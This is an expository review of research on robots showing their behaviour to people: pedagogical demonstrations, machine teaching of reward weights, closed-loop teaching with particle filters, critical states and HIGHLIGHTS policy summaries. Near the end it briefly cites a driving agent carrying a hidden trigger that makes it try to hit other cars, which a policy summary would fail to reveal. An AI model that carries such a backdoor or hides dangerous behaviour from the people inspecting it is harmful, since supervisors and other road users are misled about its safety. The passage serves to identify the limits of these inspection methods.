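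In the second experiment, each of three colours was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People who were demonstrating the task returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. This repetition did not significantly reduce their points.

A later version of the model, in Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, makes the trade-off between doing the task and teaching explicit. The demonstrator maximises the task reward plus κ × [b′(θ*) − b(θ*)] at each step. With κ = 0, it only does the task. Since the probability b(θ*) can rise by at most 1, a complete lesson can add at most κ task points, if later gains count as much as early ones.

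### When the observer knows it is a demonstration

An observer who knows that a display is deliberate should replace P_do with P_show in Bayes' rule. A literal observer sees a detour across an orange square as slightly wasteful behaviour that would be worse if orange were dangerous, whereas an observer who expects a demonstration sees that the demonstrator took the detour in order to step on orange. The second observer can also learn from what the demonstrator left out, because someone trying to show which colours are safe would probably have stepped on purple too if it were safe.

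*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a smaller example, in which a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The logic is the same if the person is watching the robot. When grass is allowed, a robot that is just working takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a robot that is demonstrating always takes the grass. When grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. If an observer starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees the robot on the pavement, the probability they give to "forbidden" rises to 2/3 if they are literal, meaning they assume the robot is just working, and to 1 if they expect a demonstration.

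If grass is in fact allowed half the time, the average distance from the truth, measured by Huang's −log b(θ*), is as follows:

| What the robot is doing | What the observer assumes | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | A demonstration | 0 |
| Demonstrating | Ordinary behaviour | 0.20 |
| Working normally | Ordinary behaviour | 0.48 |
| Working normally | A demonstration | Infinite |

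In the last row, the observer is certain of their conclusion but wrong a quarter of the time. Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds, apart from possible ties, in any task where demonstrator and observer share the same payoff. An observer who expects a demonstration interprets one best, so the first row is at least as good as the second. A demonstrator who adapts to a literal observer does at least as well with that observer as one who doesn't, so the second row is at least as good as the third. A literal observer interprets ordinary behaviour best, so the third row is at least as good as the fourth. The proof assumes that observers draw the best possible conclusion from their assumption about the demonstrator, but real people only approximate this.

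A person who assumes a robot is teaching them when it is only doing its task can become badly overconfident in their model of the robot. The opposite mistake, assuming the robot is only doing its task when it is teaching, carries little risk. The danger is greatest for a robot that alternates between teaching and working, such as a car that demonstrates its driving style and then drives to the office.

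Milli and Dragan also compared the two readings on the human demonstrations from the second showing-and-doing experiment, with a computer as the observer. As the theory predicts, reading ordinary behaviour as teaching led to significantly worse guesses than reading teaching literally. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal reading did slightly but not significantly better. One likely reason, for which Milli and Dragan found evidence, is that people vary in how much they teach.

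Human observers gained a little from knowing their partner was deliberately showing them something. Ho, Littman and colleagues took 464 demonstrations from the earlier experiment, half of them showing and half doing, and gave each observer one to watch. They told some observers that their partner was deliberately showing them which colours were safe. Each observer then judged the three colours and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment in more detail.

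Watching a showing demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while being told that the demonstration was deliberate multiplied them by 1.14. If 80% of judgements would otherwise have been right, these effects would raise the share to about 86% and 82%. But they raised confidence by nearly the same amount, 3.3 and 3.6 points respectively. Telling observers that the demonstration was deliberate had no significantly greater effect when this was true, so some may have paid closer attention after hearing that someone was trying to teach them.

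A robot's movements may seem communicative even if no one has told the observer that they are. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people take movements as communication when they make little sense as attempts to change the world, especially if they are repetitive. An arm that swings far out on its way to a bottle fits this description, as does a robot that repeats a loop of actions. The planner assumes that people read the robot's motion literally, but they become less likely to do so the more the robot exaggerates.

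Perceived intention matters in other kinds of communication too. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025) reports six word-learning experiments on how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Listeners drew similar conclusions from words and from actions such as pointing, but not when the gestures before the words weren't part of a deliberate attempt to communicate.

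This kind of reasoning might also explain why one-sided examples misled people in the driving study. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that a friend who says they ate some of the pizza implies that some is left, because otherwise they would have said they ate it all. A participant who saw only merges in front might have assumed that a helpful teacher would have included a merge behind if the car ever made one. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that a computer had picked the examples at random. If those participants made the mistake less often, poor memory or weak inference would not fully explain the mistake.

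### Learning the observer model from data

Designers could avoid some of these assumptions by training a model on what people conclude from watching robots. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) lists supervised observer models, which learn to predict the goal a person will infer, among several learning-based approaches to legible motion. Shi and colleagues considered the observer's actual belief impractical to obtain directly, so they calculated a substitute from the robot's position.

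Learned models need a lot of data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models by psychologists and economists usually beat standard machine learning. Later researchers collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and a neural network with no built-in theory outperformed every existing theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data. Huang's driving studies tested people on only six situations with four trajectories each, so a network trained on those ratings alone would have very little to learn from. Adjusting a structured model, such as one that mixes existing theories, would be more realistic.

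A network that models the observer also has to represent what a person believes separately from what is true. Ho and Griffiths describe networks that were trained on the behaviour of many artificial agents and learned to infer their goals and, to some extent, their false beliefs. Other research they cite found standard networks had trouble representing false beliefs explicitly. An observer model with this weakness would tend to treat passengers as if they knew things that only the car's designers know. The review dates from 2021, so these results may not apply to current systems.

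Predicting people more accurately does not guarantee better teaching. Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of how people demonstrate could make a computer worse at inferring what they meant. In robot transparency, the human makes the inferences instead, but a model of the observer could still predict most ratings well and fail on the few unusual examples that a planner is most likely to select.

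Researchers can get many answers from language models without recruiting anyone. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) cites studies that used language models in place of human participants in behavioural research. The models tended to give positive answers, gave different answers when the prompt was reworded, and had difficulty predicting individuals. These findings are not about predicting what someone will infer from a robot's motion, but each weakness would matter there. A positive bias could make confusing motion look clear, and sensitivity to wording would make it hard to tell whether one lesson was better than another. Difficulty predicting individuals would matter more for a lesson designed for one passenger than for a video shown to thousands.

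## Teaching that adapts to what the person has understood

Huang's algorithm chose all the examples in each driving lesson before anyone watched it. It tracked what an imagined observer would believe after each example, so a participant who misread the second example saw the same third example as everyone else. A human teacher would ask a question to check what the participant had understood. Between 2021 and 2024, Lee, Admoni and Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University worked towards a robot that does this. The robot shows an example of its behaviour, asks the person to predict what it would do in another situation, corrects any mistake, and uses the answer to choose the next example.

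### Cutting down the possible reward weights

The work began with exact inference, in which the person uses every choice the robot makes to rule out some reward weights. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses the example of a delivery robot on a grid. Each action reduces the robot's reward by 1, and each muddy square reduces it by 3. The person knows that both reduce the reward, but not by how much. If the robot takes two extra actions to go around a muddy square, the person can infer that the mud would reduce the reward by at least as much as two actions.

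A designer can fix the scale of the weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1. With three features, the possible weights then form the surface of a sphere. Each choice the robot makes rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the sphere's centre, and the true weights lie in the region that remains. With only two features, mud and actions, the sphere becomes a circle. A person who assumes that each action carries a penalty starts with half of the circle, an arc of 180°. Seeing the robot take the two-action detour narrows this to an arc of 26.6°, where the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for an action.

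A perfect learner learns more from an example that leaves a smaller region of possible weights. Lee and colleagues suspected that such examples are also harder for people to understand, so they arranged their lessons from easy to hard. For the delivery task, the algorithm sorted 25,600 possible demonstrations into six groups by region size, drew from every other group and started with the largest regions. It ended with the few examples that together narrow the weights as far as possible. When several examples were suitable, it picked the one that looked most like the previous example, and then the one with the least irrelevant mud. A person could then trace a change in the robot's path to a single change in the map.

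Region size also indicates how difficult a test question is. If many different weights lead to the robot's actual path, a person with only a rough idea of the weights can still predict that path.

Lee and colleagues tested this in two studies with 162 people recruited through Prolific. Participants watched examples from three grid tasks: delivering a package, choosing between two goals, and reaching a goal with the option of a skateboard that reduced the effort of moving. They then predicted the robot's path on six new maps per task. The researchers drew the mud and the skateboard as plain coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on everyday knowledge. Region size predicted a question's difficulty well, with participants answering 89% of the easy questions correctly, 68% of the medium and 36% of the hard.

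The amount of information an example carried was a poor guide to how much people learned from it. In the first study, 54 people saw two or three examples per task that carried low, medium or maximum information. They then answered 67%, 65% and 61% of the questions correctly, respectively, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). People also rated the maximum-information examples as the least informative.

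In the second study, 108 people saw five examples per task, and showing the examples from easy to hard worked about as well as showing them in reverse. People who saw only highly informative examples had similar overall scores, but scored 46% on hard questions, against 34% for the easy-to-hard group (p = 0.05). Simple, similar-looking examples raised accuracy on hard questions from 31% to 45%, but they had no significant effect overall and people found them more puzzling. This comparison overstates their benefit, because the other group saw examples chosen to be cluttered and unlike one another.

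People did best on questions that were about as difficult as their examples, which suggests that some of them were matching new maps to remembered ones, as in Huang's hybrid model. One participant described memorising the patterns of each level. But when two coders sorted 47 comments, each found at least three times as many about weighing rewards as about copying the robot's actions.

### Showing what the person does not expect

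An example of the robot's behaviour teaches a person nothing if they would have predicted it anyway, even if it carries a lot of information in theory. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) therefore compares the robot's path with the counterfactual, which is the path the person would have expected. An example is informative when the two paths differ.

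After the two-action detour, the person knows that mud is costly but not how costly. The robot next comes to a place with two muddy squares, where avoiding the mud would take four extra actions. Someone who thinks mud is worse than that expects another detour. The robot goes straight through, so mud can cost at most four actions. (The arithmetic requires that the direct path crosses only one of the two squares. Crossing both would cost 6, and the robot would go around.)

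In symbols, let μ(ξ) be the feature totals along a path, here the number of muddy squares and the number of actions. If ξ* is the robot's path and ξ_θ′ is the path that someone who believes in weights θ′ would expect, the example shows that

θ · [μ(ξ*) − μ(ξ_θ′)] ≥ 0

On the first map, the robot crosses one fewer muddy square than the person expected and takes two more actions, so −θ_mud + 2θ_action ≥ 0. On the second map, it crosses one more muddy square and takes four fewer actions, so θ_mud − 4θ_action ≥ 0. If the action weight is −1, the mud weight must be between −4 and −2. When the robot does exactly what the person expected, the difference is zero and the inequality rules out no weights.

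On a square grid without diagonal moves, a detour always adds an even number of actions, so no other example with a single muddy square in the way could narrow the range further. An example with three muddy squares in a row could. The first two rows below show Lee and colleagues' case, and the other two continue it.

| What the robot does | Possible cost of mud, in actions | Arc left |
|---|---|---|
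| Takes two extra actions to avoid one muddy square | 2 or more | 26.6° |
| Crosses one muddy square to save four actions | 2 to 4 | 12.5° |
| Takes eight extra actions to avoid three muddy squares | 2.7 to 4 | 6.5° |
| Crosses three muddy squares to save ten actions | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.9° |

Exact inference, as Cakmak and Lopes used it, would not capture what the second map is meant to teach. It compares the robot's path only with paths that differ in one action and then follow the robot's own policy. On this map, such a path might go around the first patch of mud and then through the next, which would not be optimal under any set of weights. The comparison leaves out the full detour, the one alternative the person probably has in mind.

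The 2022 algorithm instead samples weights the person might currently believe in and works out the path each would lead them to expect. It does this for every available map, picks the example that would shrink the region the most, updates the region and repeats. The list is still fixed in advance, but each example depends on what the earlier ones should have taught.

The researchers also made their measure of test difficulty depend on what the person believes. A question is now hard if few of the weights the person considers possible lead to the right answer. Suppose someone has seen only the two-action detour and finds every point on the remaining arc equally likely. About 47% of those weights lead to the correct prediction that the robot will cross one muddy square to save four actions, and 64% lead to the correct prediction that it will cross one to save six.

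The study had 216 participants, four of whom the researchers excluded. The tasks were delivery, the skateboard, and a grid with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties. People saw five or seven examples per task, chosen using either counterfactuals or the 2021 method. Half of the lessons introduced the features gradually, for instance covering mud and actions before battery charging. Counterfactual examples raised accuracy on hard questions from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), with no significant effect overall. They also took more mental effort. Introducing features gradually had no significant overall effect either.

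The lower average score on easy questions came mainly from one group. People who saw counterfactual examples with all the features mixed together got 75% of the easy questions right, while the other three groups got between 88% and 91%. So counterfactual examples did no visible harm when the robot taught a few features at a time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have been too far from what this group expected.

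### A loop of demonstrations and tests

How surprising an example should be depends on the learner. Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, borrows the idea of a zone of proximal development from education research. Material in this zone is neither too easy nor too difficult given what the learner currently understands. People learn at different speeds, so the robot has to keep checking what each person understands.

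A region with hard edges is unsuitable for this. Suppose a person sees the two-action detour, which rules out every cost of mud below 2, and then predicts on a test that the robot will walk through mud to save two actions. That answer implies a cost of at most 2. The person clearly has some belief about the cost, but only a cost of exactly 2 fits both the example and the answer.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023), in *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, instead model the person's belief with a particle filter, a large set of candidate weights called particles, each with its own probability. Every example or wrong answer still draws a boundary, but a particle on the wrong side only loses probability. In the fuller version, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, multiply each particle's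 probability by a factor that is proportional to

1 if n · x ≥ 0, and exp(κ n · x) if n · x < 0

Here x is the particle's position on the sphere, n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the consistent side, and κ sets how strict the update is. A particle on the inconsistent side loses more probability the further it is from the boundary.

Suppose there are three equally likely particles, in which mud costs 0, 1 or 3 actions, and κ has a made-up value of 5. After the person sees the two-action detour, the particles' probabilities are 0.01, 0.17 and 0.82. If the person then wrongly predicts a walk through the mud, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.29 and 0.69. The robot still estimates that the person probably has the right idea, but it is less confident and gives more weight to the possibility that they think mud costs no more than an ordinary step.

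After several updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability. The filter then draws a new set, with more particles near the likely beliefs. If a person's answers strongly contradict the filter's estimate of their beliefs, the filter resets. Huang's driving work instead kept the same 1,000 candidates throughout and only changed their probabilities.

The robot uses the filter to run a lesson on one part of the reward function at a time, such as the upper and lower limits on the cost of mud:

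1. It shows examples that each add one new limit.
2. It asks the person to predict its path on a new map that looks quite different from the examples.
3. If the prediction is wrong, it shows the correct path beside the person's answer, then a simple example aimed at the mistake, then another test.
4. If the person fails again, it gives only tests and corrections until they get one right, then moves on to the next lesson.

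The fourth step relies on the testing effect, the finding that people learn more when they spend part of their study time on tests. A test therefore helps the person learn, and the robot also learns what they believe from their answers.

In a 2024 study of 206 people, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of teaching and analysed data from 68 people per group. One group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance using counterfactuals. Another also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer, and the last went through the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for every group, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task. Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's path on six new maps per task. The researchers scored the answers by regret, the difference in reward between the best path and the person's path.

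| Teaching | Average regret | Regret in the skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 | not reported as different |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full loop cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the reduction came from the harder skateboard task. Judging by the averages, regret in the delivery task fell only from about 0.22 to 0.15. The group with tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

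This is better evidence than the three earlier studies gave, because the improvement holds across all the questions. But the groups with tests practised predicting paths, which was also the task in the final assessment, while the demonstration group only watched. No group went through the full loop with follow-up examples picked at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the particle filter rather than from practice and extra help.

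Participants didn't notice the benefit. Their ratings of attention, how much each step helped and overall understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. In the skateboard task, people who got tests and corrections without further examples rated the teaching less usable than people who only watched (2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5). Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

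### Choosing examples from a simulated belief

Another way to avoid a fixed list of candidates is to let the reward function take any value. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe such a method in a short paper in the proceedings that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, collected from a workshop on how machines can model other minds. The method simulates the person's belief with Bayesian inference over rewards and takes samples θ₁, …, θ_N from it. A planner then looks for actions with a high value of

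P(a | s, θ*) / [(1/N) Σ P(a | s, θᵢ)]

The score is the action's probability under the true reward function divided by the probability the person assigns to it. Suppose the robot would go straight through the mud 90% of the time. Half of the samples representing the person's belief also give a probability of 90%, and the other half give 10%. The average is 50%, so the action scores 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Once the person has learned the true weights, both probabilities are 90% and the same action scores 1.

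By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which seeing the action multiplies the observer's probability for θ*. Its logarithm is Huang's reward for an example. A rare action can score highly if the person expects it to be even rarer. For example, an action that the robot takes 1% of the time scores 10 if the person expects it 0.1% of the time. The planner may therefore demonstrate something the robot hardly ever does, unless the designer excludes such actions.

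Choudhury and colleagues report that the method beat baselines in simulation, and they illustrate it on a small grid with three goals. They had not yet compared it with other teaching algorithms or tested it with people. The method also doesn't involve asking the person anything, so its estimate of their belief can drift from what they actually believe, as Huang's can.

### Contrast, variation and mistakes

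Lee's group took ideas from education research one at a time. Booth, Sharma and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022) that the whole field should start from theories of how people learn concepts. Zewe (2022) reports in *How to help humans understand robots* that they analysed 35 papers on teaching between humans and robots and found that many used parts of these theories, probably by accident.

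Booth and colleagues rely on two theories. Variation theory, whose full sequence is repetition, contrast, generalisation and variation, implies that people should see a robot in varied settings and also see it make mistakes. Analogical transfer theory holds that people understand a new thing by comparing it with something familiar, so a robot arm that looks human but moves differently encourages the wrong comparison. Booth and colleagues had not tested their recommendations at the time, but some of the results above are relevant to them.

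The evidence for contrast is fairly good. In Huang's study, people who had seen the car merge only in front misjudged when it would merge behind. Booth, Shah and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a robot only succeed or only fail get a biased impression of its competence. The 2021 finding that similar-looking examples help also fits, because contrast is easier to notice when little else changes. But that study varied similarity and simplicity together, so either could explain the result. Order has less support. Lee and colleagues arranged their examples by difficulty but did not test the sequence that variation theory proposes.

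With counterfactual examples, the robot always behaves optimally, and the person imagines the other path for contrast. Booth and colleagues want people to see negative examples directly, so that they understand what the robot is not. Researchers seldom show such examples because doing so seems counterintuitive.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, came close to testing this. The thesis used the delivery and skateboard tasks and gave all 39 participants the same demonstrations and practice maps. One group predicted the robot's path as usual, a second also explained their reasoning in writing, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan took the wrong paths from the most common mistakes in the 2024 data. Participants who answered incorrectly saw the correct answer. All participants took a final test straight away,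 and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either test, in how these changed between the tests, or in ratings of understanding and mental load. The two groups that wrote explanations got slightly more answers right on the later test than on the first, while the control group got slightly fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign that explanations and erroneous examples help people remember, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group also did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the people who stayed may have been unusually keen.

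With 12 to 14 people per group, the study could have missed a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40. The wrong paths were also the same for everyone, so some participants had to correct a mistake they would never have made. A particle filter could pick the error each person is likely to make, but Narayan kept the lessons fixed.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, two mostly copied earlier examples, and the rest restated the task or wrote about their own confusion. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did better, although this may only mean that stronger participants prefer to reason that way. Asking for an explanation may also encourage people to reason more than they otherwise would.

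The studies by Lee and colleagues and by Narayan provide little evidence about analogies, because the researchers disguised mud and skateboards as abstract shapes to keep participants from using everyday knowledge. A passenger in a self-driving car has expectations from years of riding with human drivers, and a particle filter that starts from a neutral belief would have to infer those expectations from the passenger's mistakes.

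## Showing how a learned policy behaves

Teaching reward weights works only for a robot with consistent trade-offs, and a neural network that steers a car may not have them. The network turns sensor readings directly into actions, and engineers stop training it when it drives well enough, possibly long before it drives optimally. The car might wait three seconds rather than cut in at one merge, then cut in to save one second at another, perhaps because it rarely met the second kind of gap in training. The wait implies a penalty of at least 3 for cutting in, and the cut implies a penalty of at most 1, so an exact observer would rule out every candidate set of weights.

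Teaching the policy directly is also hard because, as Huang points out, an observer learns little about other states from one example. Suppose a robot can go left or right in each of 20 states, and any combination is possible, which gives about a million policies. Seeing the robot's choice in one state rules out half of them, but the remaining policies are still evenly split between left and right in each of the other 19 states. Even after seeing the robot's choice in 19 states, an observer would have to guess what it does in the last one.

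That is the worst case, since real networks usually respond alike to similar inputs, so an example tells an observer something about similar states. But a passenger can't see which situations the network treats as similar, and a car can meet too many situations to demonstrate them all.

### States where the action matters

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, avoid most of this work by showing only critical states, where a few actions are much better than the rest. For example, a car is in a critical state when the car in front brakes hard and it must slow down at once, but not when it is on an empty motorway and can speed up slightly or drift a little to the left without consequence.

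In a small example from Huang's thesis, a robot on a grid can only move up or right and cannot enter grey squares. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching one goal and 1 for reaching the other. Only one square is critical, because a wrong move there makes the better goal unreachable.

There are two ways to find such states. One uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

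H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A state is critical if H(s) is below a threshold t. The other uses Q-values, the rewards the robot can expect after each action. A state is critical if the best action is better than the average action by more than a threshold:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The made-up values below are for a car with four steering options. The entropy column is for a policy whose probabilities rise exponentially with the Q-values.

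| Situation | Q-values | Best minus average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Barrier on one side | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Only one safe gap | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 0.00 |

Both measures identify the single safe gap, but the entropy measure depends on how the policy was trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises reward alone, may produce a policy that always takes the best action, even when the next best is almost as good. The policy's entropy is then close to zero in every state, so every state looks critical.

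Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy training, which encourages the policy to act randomly when doing so loses little reward. At each step, the training adds αH(s) to the ordinary reward, where α sets the weight given to randomness. For a single decision, the best policy under this rule follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. With α = 0.5, two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1 get probabilities of 55% and 45%. If the rewards differ by 5, the better action gets more than 99.99%.

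Even then, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable, because a policy's entropy can increase without its behaviour becoming more varied. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command beyond the maximum as the maximum, a policy can spread its probability over many such commands and still turn the wheel by the same amount each time.

Both measures depend on what the network has learned, which may be wrong. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024), which applies the method to simulated climate policy, loosely describes critical states as those where the policy is more certain which action is correct. But a policy can be certain and mistaken, or uncertain in a dangerous situation.

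### From 10,000 steps to ten examples

Many critical states look alike, so showing all of them would waste the viewer's time. Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They sorted these into ten groups with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, and showed people how the policy acted in the most critical state of each group.

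The algorithm measured similarity by the activity in the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before its output. This measure groups situations that the network handles alike, but people may group them differently. A passenger who sees the car brake for a lorry will probably expect it to brake for a bus, even though the network may represent the two differently.

Ten examples also cannot fully support the researchers' assurance that the policy has no strong preference in other states. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring tenth of states, whatever their scores, so a type of situation may be missing because it scored just below the cutoff or was grouped with a more critical one. A viewer cannot distinguish these omissions from a situation whose importance the policy has failed to learn.

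### When a supervisor should take over

People can first use the examples to decide whether to use the robot. Huang and colleagues describe a car whose critical states include red lights, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. One person might refuse to ride in it because a car doesn't need to stop at an empty crossing. Another might accept the ride but watch for people crossing the road elsewhere, because the examples didn't include any.

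Once the robot is running, what its supervisor should do depends on whether the supervisor considers the state critical and whether the robot's critical states include it:

| Supervisor considers the state critical | Robot's critical states include it | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the robot alone, because the choice of action matters little |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the robot alone, having already seen and approved what it does |
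| Yes | No | Take over |

Without the examples, the supervisor could not tell the last two rows apart. To use the rule, the supervisor must know the task well and notice what is missing from the examples, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable mental burden. The supervisor must also be able to act in time, and a car's passenger might have only a second or two to remember whether the examples included anything similar.

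### People noticed wrong actions more than missing states

Huang and colleagues first used the video game Pong to test how people react to different faults. In Pong, a player's choice matters most when the ball has nearly reached their paddle. The researchers wrote five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one kind of error. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, one showed a wrong action, and two included states that weren't critical. A sixth group of participants saw no examples and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

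The 72 participants, about 12 per group, rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take over in each of six situations. They agreed beforehand that only two of the six were critical. Participants who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use the robot, and thought it needed more help than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). Leaving out critical states or including unnecessary ones did not lower trust.

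This is a problem for the method because the supervisor must take over when a critical state is missing. People who saw either faulty set tended to take over somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Another reason may be that people can see a wrong action in the example, but they can notice a missing state only if they already have it in mind.

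Almost half of the people who had seen the policy act correctly in a critical situation would still have taken over needlessly in a similar one.

### Telling a better driver from a worse one

The second study used critical states from two trained driving policies. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. Both steered a simulated car past slower traffic. They performed almost equally well, with A crashing once every 700 steps and B once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the policies could steer but not brake. However, B failed in a few simple situations that A handled, and at least two of B's critical states weren't really critical.

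Sixty people judged both policies. One group saw each policy's ten critical states, another saw its actions in random states, and the rest watched it drive for a minute. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical. Only the group that saw critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from B than from A (p = 0.001).

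They tended to favour A when asked about their trust in the robot, their willingness to use it and whether it needed help, but these differences were not significant. They did agree significantly more with A than with B about which situations were crucial (p = 0.01), so they seem to have noticed that some of B's critical states were unnecessary.

The takeover result is promising, but its p-value probably overstates the evidence. Sixty people each judged two policies in seven situations, giving 840 ratings, and the published degrees of freedom, 777, imply that the analysis counted each rating separately. It allowed for some people being generally quicker to take over than others. But if people also differ in how strongly they favour one policy, the same person's answers across the seven situations are not independent evidence. The study also tested only one pair of policies, so another pair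 might give a different result.

People who saw critical states were also less likely to take over from either policy than people in the other two groups. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, but less intervention is an improvement only if the remaining takeovers come at the right moments.

Suppose a policy fails in two of seven situations, and a supervisor takes over 60% of the time in each. On average, the supervisor misses 0.8 failures and intervenes needlessly three times. If seeing critical states lowers the takeover rate to 50% in every situation, the supervisor intervenes needlessly 2.5 times but misses one failure. In the study, policy B failed in at least two of the seven critical situations. The significant result combines all seven, so it doesn't show that people took over in the ones B couldn't handle.

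Critical states may also be reassuring because the policy strongly prefers some action in them, often because it has learned those situations well. Dangers it has failed to recognise won't appear. A policy with serious gaps could therefore produce examples that look competent, although B's examples showed simpler traffic than A's, which a careful viewer might have noticed.

Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect not, because such a policy may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. This is plausible, but they did not test either policy on unfamiliar roads.

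### Clips that show what happens next

Critical states belong to a wider family of methods that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls policy summaries. Another early one is an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, which works like a sports highlights reel. It measures importance by the difference between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

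This would rate the barrier and the single safe gap equally, at 10, because one terrible option makes a state important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may make little sense when there are many actions, since an agent would never consider the worst one. Comparing the best action with the average reduces this problem.

The algorithm ran an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments. It showed each as a 40-step clip ending ten steps after that moment, so viewers could see the consequences. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repetition by comparing each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary, and replacing that one if the new moment is more important.

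Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, so they knew which played best. In two experiments, 40 and 48 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus for picking the better player. HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 2.4 over random clips in the first experiment and 3.1 in the second. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised them by a factor of 5.2. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, these factors would raise that to about 78%, 82% and 89%.

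Watching only the start of a game was especially misleading. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and people often chose the worst agent over it. People's confidence also did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the middle and best agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

Researchers still used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline in 2025, for instance in *From Actions to Words*, which develops written summaries. HIGHLIGHTS shares some weaknesses with critical states. A poorly trained agent may misjudge which moments matter, so Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. The driving study could have tried this by showing how B acted in the states that A's Q-values marked as critical, which might have exposed dangers that B had not learned to recognise.

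Separate summaries can also hide the differences between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if agents act similarly in the most important states, their HIGHLIGHTS clips may look alike even when one is much better overall. No summary can show behaviour that never arose in the simulations used to make it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that behaves normally until a trigger makes it try to hit other cars. If the trigger never occurred in the simulated drives, the agent's summary would make it look safe.

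### Whether people copy or infer

A summary is useful only if people can use it to predict what the agent will do in other situations. They might infer the agent's rewards or, as in Huang's exemplar model, expect it to repeat what it did in a similar situation. Researchers call the second approach imitation learning when a machine does it.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes summaries built for each kind of learner. In simulations, a summary generally worked best when its design matched the way the learner reasoned. On nine questions later given to people, a simulated learner got 67% to 100% right with a matching summary and 11% to 33% with a mismatched one.

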